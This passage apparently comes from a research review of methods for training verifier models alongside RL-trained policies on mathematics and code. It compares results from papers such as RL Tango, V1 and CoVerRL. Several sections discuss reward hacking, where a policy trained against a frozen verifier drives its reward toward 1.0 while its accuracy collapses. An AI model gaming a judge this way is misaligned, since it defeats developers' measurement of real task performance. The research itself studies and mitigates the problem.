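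At each step of policy training, the verifier scores 16 solutions per question, and the policy learns from the scores through GRPO. Then a program that compares final answers picks a solution it marks as correct, and another model rewrites that solution to end in a wrong answer. The verifier learns to score the correct version higher, using the same loss as the Bradley–Terry reward models in the previous section.

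The team compared this method with using a frozen copy of the verifier and with using the program itself as the reward. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward for the policy | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No policy training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen verifier | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated verifier | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| Program that compares answers | 57.5 | 42.2 |

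For Qwen, the paper reports an average score of 54.93 before training and 38.91 after training with the frozen verifier, but the five scores it lists in each case average to 54.57 and 29.17. Both sets of figures show that training with the frozen verifier made the policy much worse. The frozen verifier's rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell sharply. With the updated verifier, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

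A static test would not have revealed the difference. The frozen verifier was 89.4 per cent accurate on VerifyBench, and the updated one stayed close to 89.7 per cent throughout training. Updating did not make the verifier noticeably better at judging solutions in general, so it must have helped mainly on the solutions this policy was writing. The right and wrong versions in each pair also share much of the policy's current style, so the verifier can't separate them by style alone.

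Hong and colleagues updated the verifier by supervised learning, which shows that preventing this collapse doesn't require RL for the judge. Their verifier kept training on the policy's latest solutions, whereas Singh's experiment updated each judge once on fixed data, which did little for two of the three. But Hong's method needs a program that can recognise correct answers, and using that program directly as the reward lowers scores by only about half a point. No such program exists for essays and advice, the tasks for which developers most need a judge.

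### Training both models by RL

*RL Tango* (2025), from a team at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, trains both the policy and the verifier by RL. The verifier starts from Qwen2.5-7B without any SFT. It assesses each step of a mathematical solution in writing, then gives a final verdict. Its reward is 1 for a correct final verdict, plus up to 0.8 for good formatting. The training data contains no labels for individual steps. The verifier gets one update for every three policy updates.

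Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. The team corrected this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of that kind in the batch. In a batch of 64 wrong solutions and 16 right ones, each right solution counts twice as much as each wrong one.

The policy learns from both the correct final answers and the verifier's assessments of its steps. Its advantage is

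$$A = (1-\alpha)A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha A_{\text{steps}}.$$

With GRPO, the weight $\alpha$ on the verifier's assessments falls from 0.1 to 0.001, so they count for little by the end of training. The team chose this schedule partly to limit reward hacking. It makes the method safer, but the experiment therefore doesn't show how well an RL-trained verifier would withstand a policy if the verifier were the only source of reward.

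After 200 updates, the policy averaged 46.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for a policy trained with GRPO using only the final answers. On four other kinds of reasoning task, it averaged 61.1, compared with 57.6 for the comparison policy.

The closest comparison between an RL-trained and an SFT-trained verifier in this setting is between *RL Tango* and PRIME, an earlier method that also updates its verifier during policy training, but by supervised learning. *RL Tango*'s final policy averaged 49.5 on the mathematics benchmarks, and PRIME's averaged 44.8. ProcessBench tests whether the verifiers themselves can find errors in the steps of a solution. The table gives F1 scores, and the two sets on the right contain the hardest problems. EurusPRM comes from PRIME's developers, and Skywork-PRM is another SFT-trained verifier.

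| Verifier, 7B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM (SFT) | 56.6 | 43.0 | 27.3 | 26.8 | 38.4 |
| Skywork-PRM (SFT) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| *RL Tango* (RL) | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |

(The paper's average of 35.1 for EurusPRM doesn't match its four scores.) The RL-trained verifier does worst on the easiest problems and leads by about ten points or more on the hardest. This would be expected if RL helped a verifier generalise to harder problems. But PRIME's verifier calculates its scores from token probabilities and writes no reasoning, while the one in *RL Tango* reasons about every step. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as those in JudgeLRM and MT-RL-Judge. *RL Tango* attributes the better generalisation to RL but includes no version of its verifier trained by SFT on the same solutions.

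*RL Tango* also tested training only one of the two models. On a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words, a frozen verifier gave inaccurate feedback. The policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than a policy trained without a verifier. The frozen verifier had learned little beyond the output format, so this result shows that a poor verifier can do harm but doesn't rule out using a good one without updates. When the team froze the policy instead, the verifier improved at first and then stopped, probably because it was given no new kinds of solution.

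### Fresh solutions may matter more than RL

*V1* (2026) used RL to train a single model both to write code and to compare solutions. One version compared solutions it had just written, while the other compared solutions the starting model had written before training began. The version with fresh solutions did better on every benchmark. Both versions used RL for the comparisons, so the advantage came from the solutions being judged.

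This fits the results from *Cooper*, where supervised updates on fresh solutions prevented the collapse. A judge trained with GRPO on a fixed dataset, by contrast, is not trained on what the policy learns to write later. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that freezing the verifier lowered the policy's results on all five benchmarks. The frozen verifier's error rate rose during training, while an updated verifier's fell.

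These methods still need some source of correct verdicts. *CoVerRL* (2026) uses the most common answer to a problem in place of an answer key. It trains the verifier to tell such answers from less common ones, then uses the verifier to improve the labels. About 90 per cent of the labels were correct by the end of training, compared with about 70 per cent for TTRL, a method that relies on majority votes alone. But counting votes requires answers short enough to match, so the method doesn't extend to open-ended requests.

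A developer can also keep the judge the same and change what it reads. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a frozen judge reads a debate between two copies of a stronger policy. The policy is a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge is the smaller Flash Lite, which solves about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The paper concludes that debate reduces reward hacking, which it defines as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. MCC measures how well the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth, and is conventionally zero for a judge that accepts everything.
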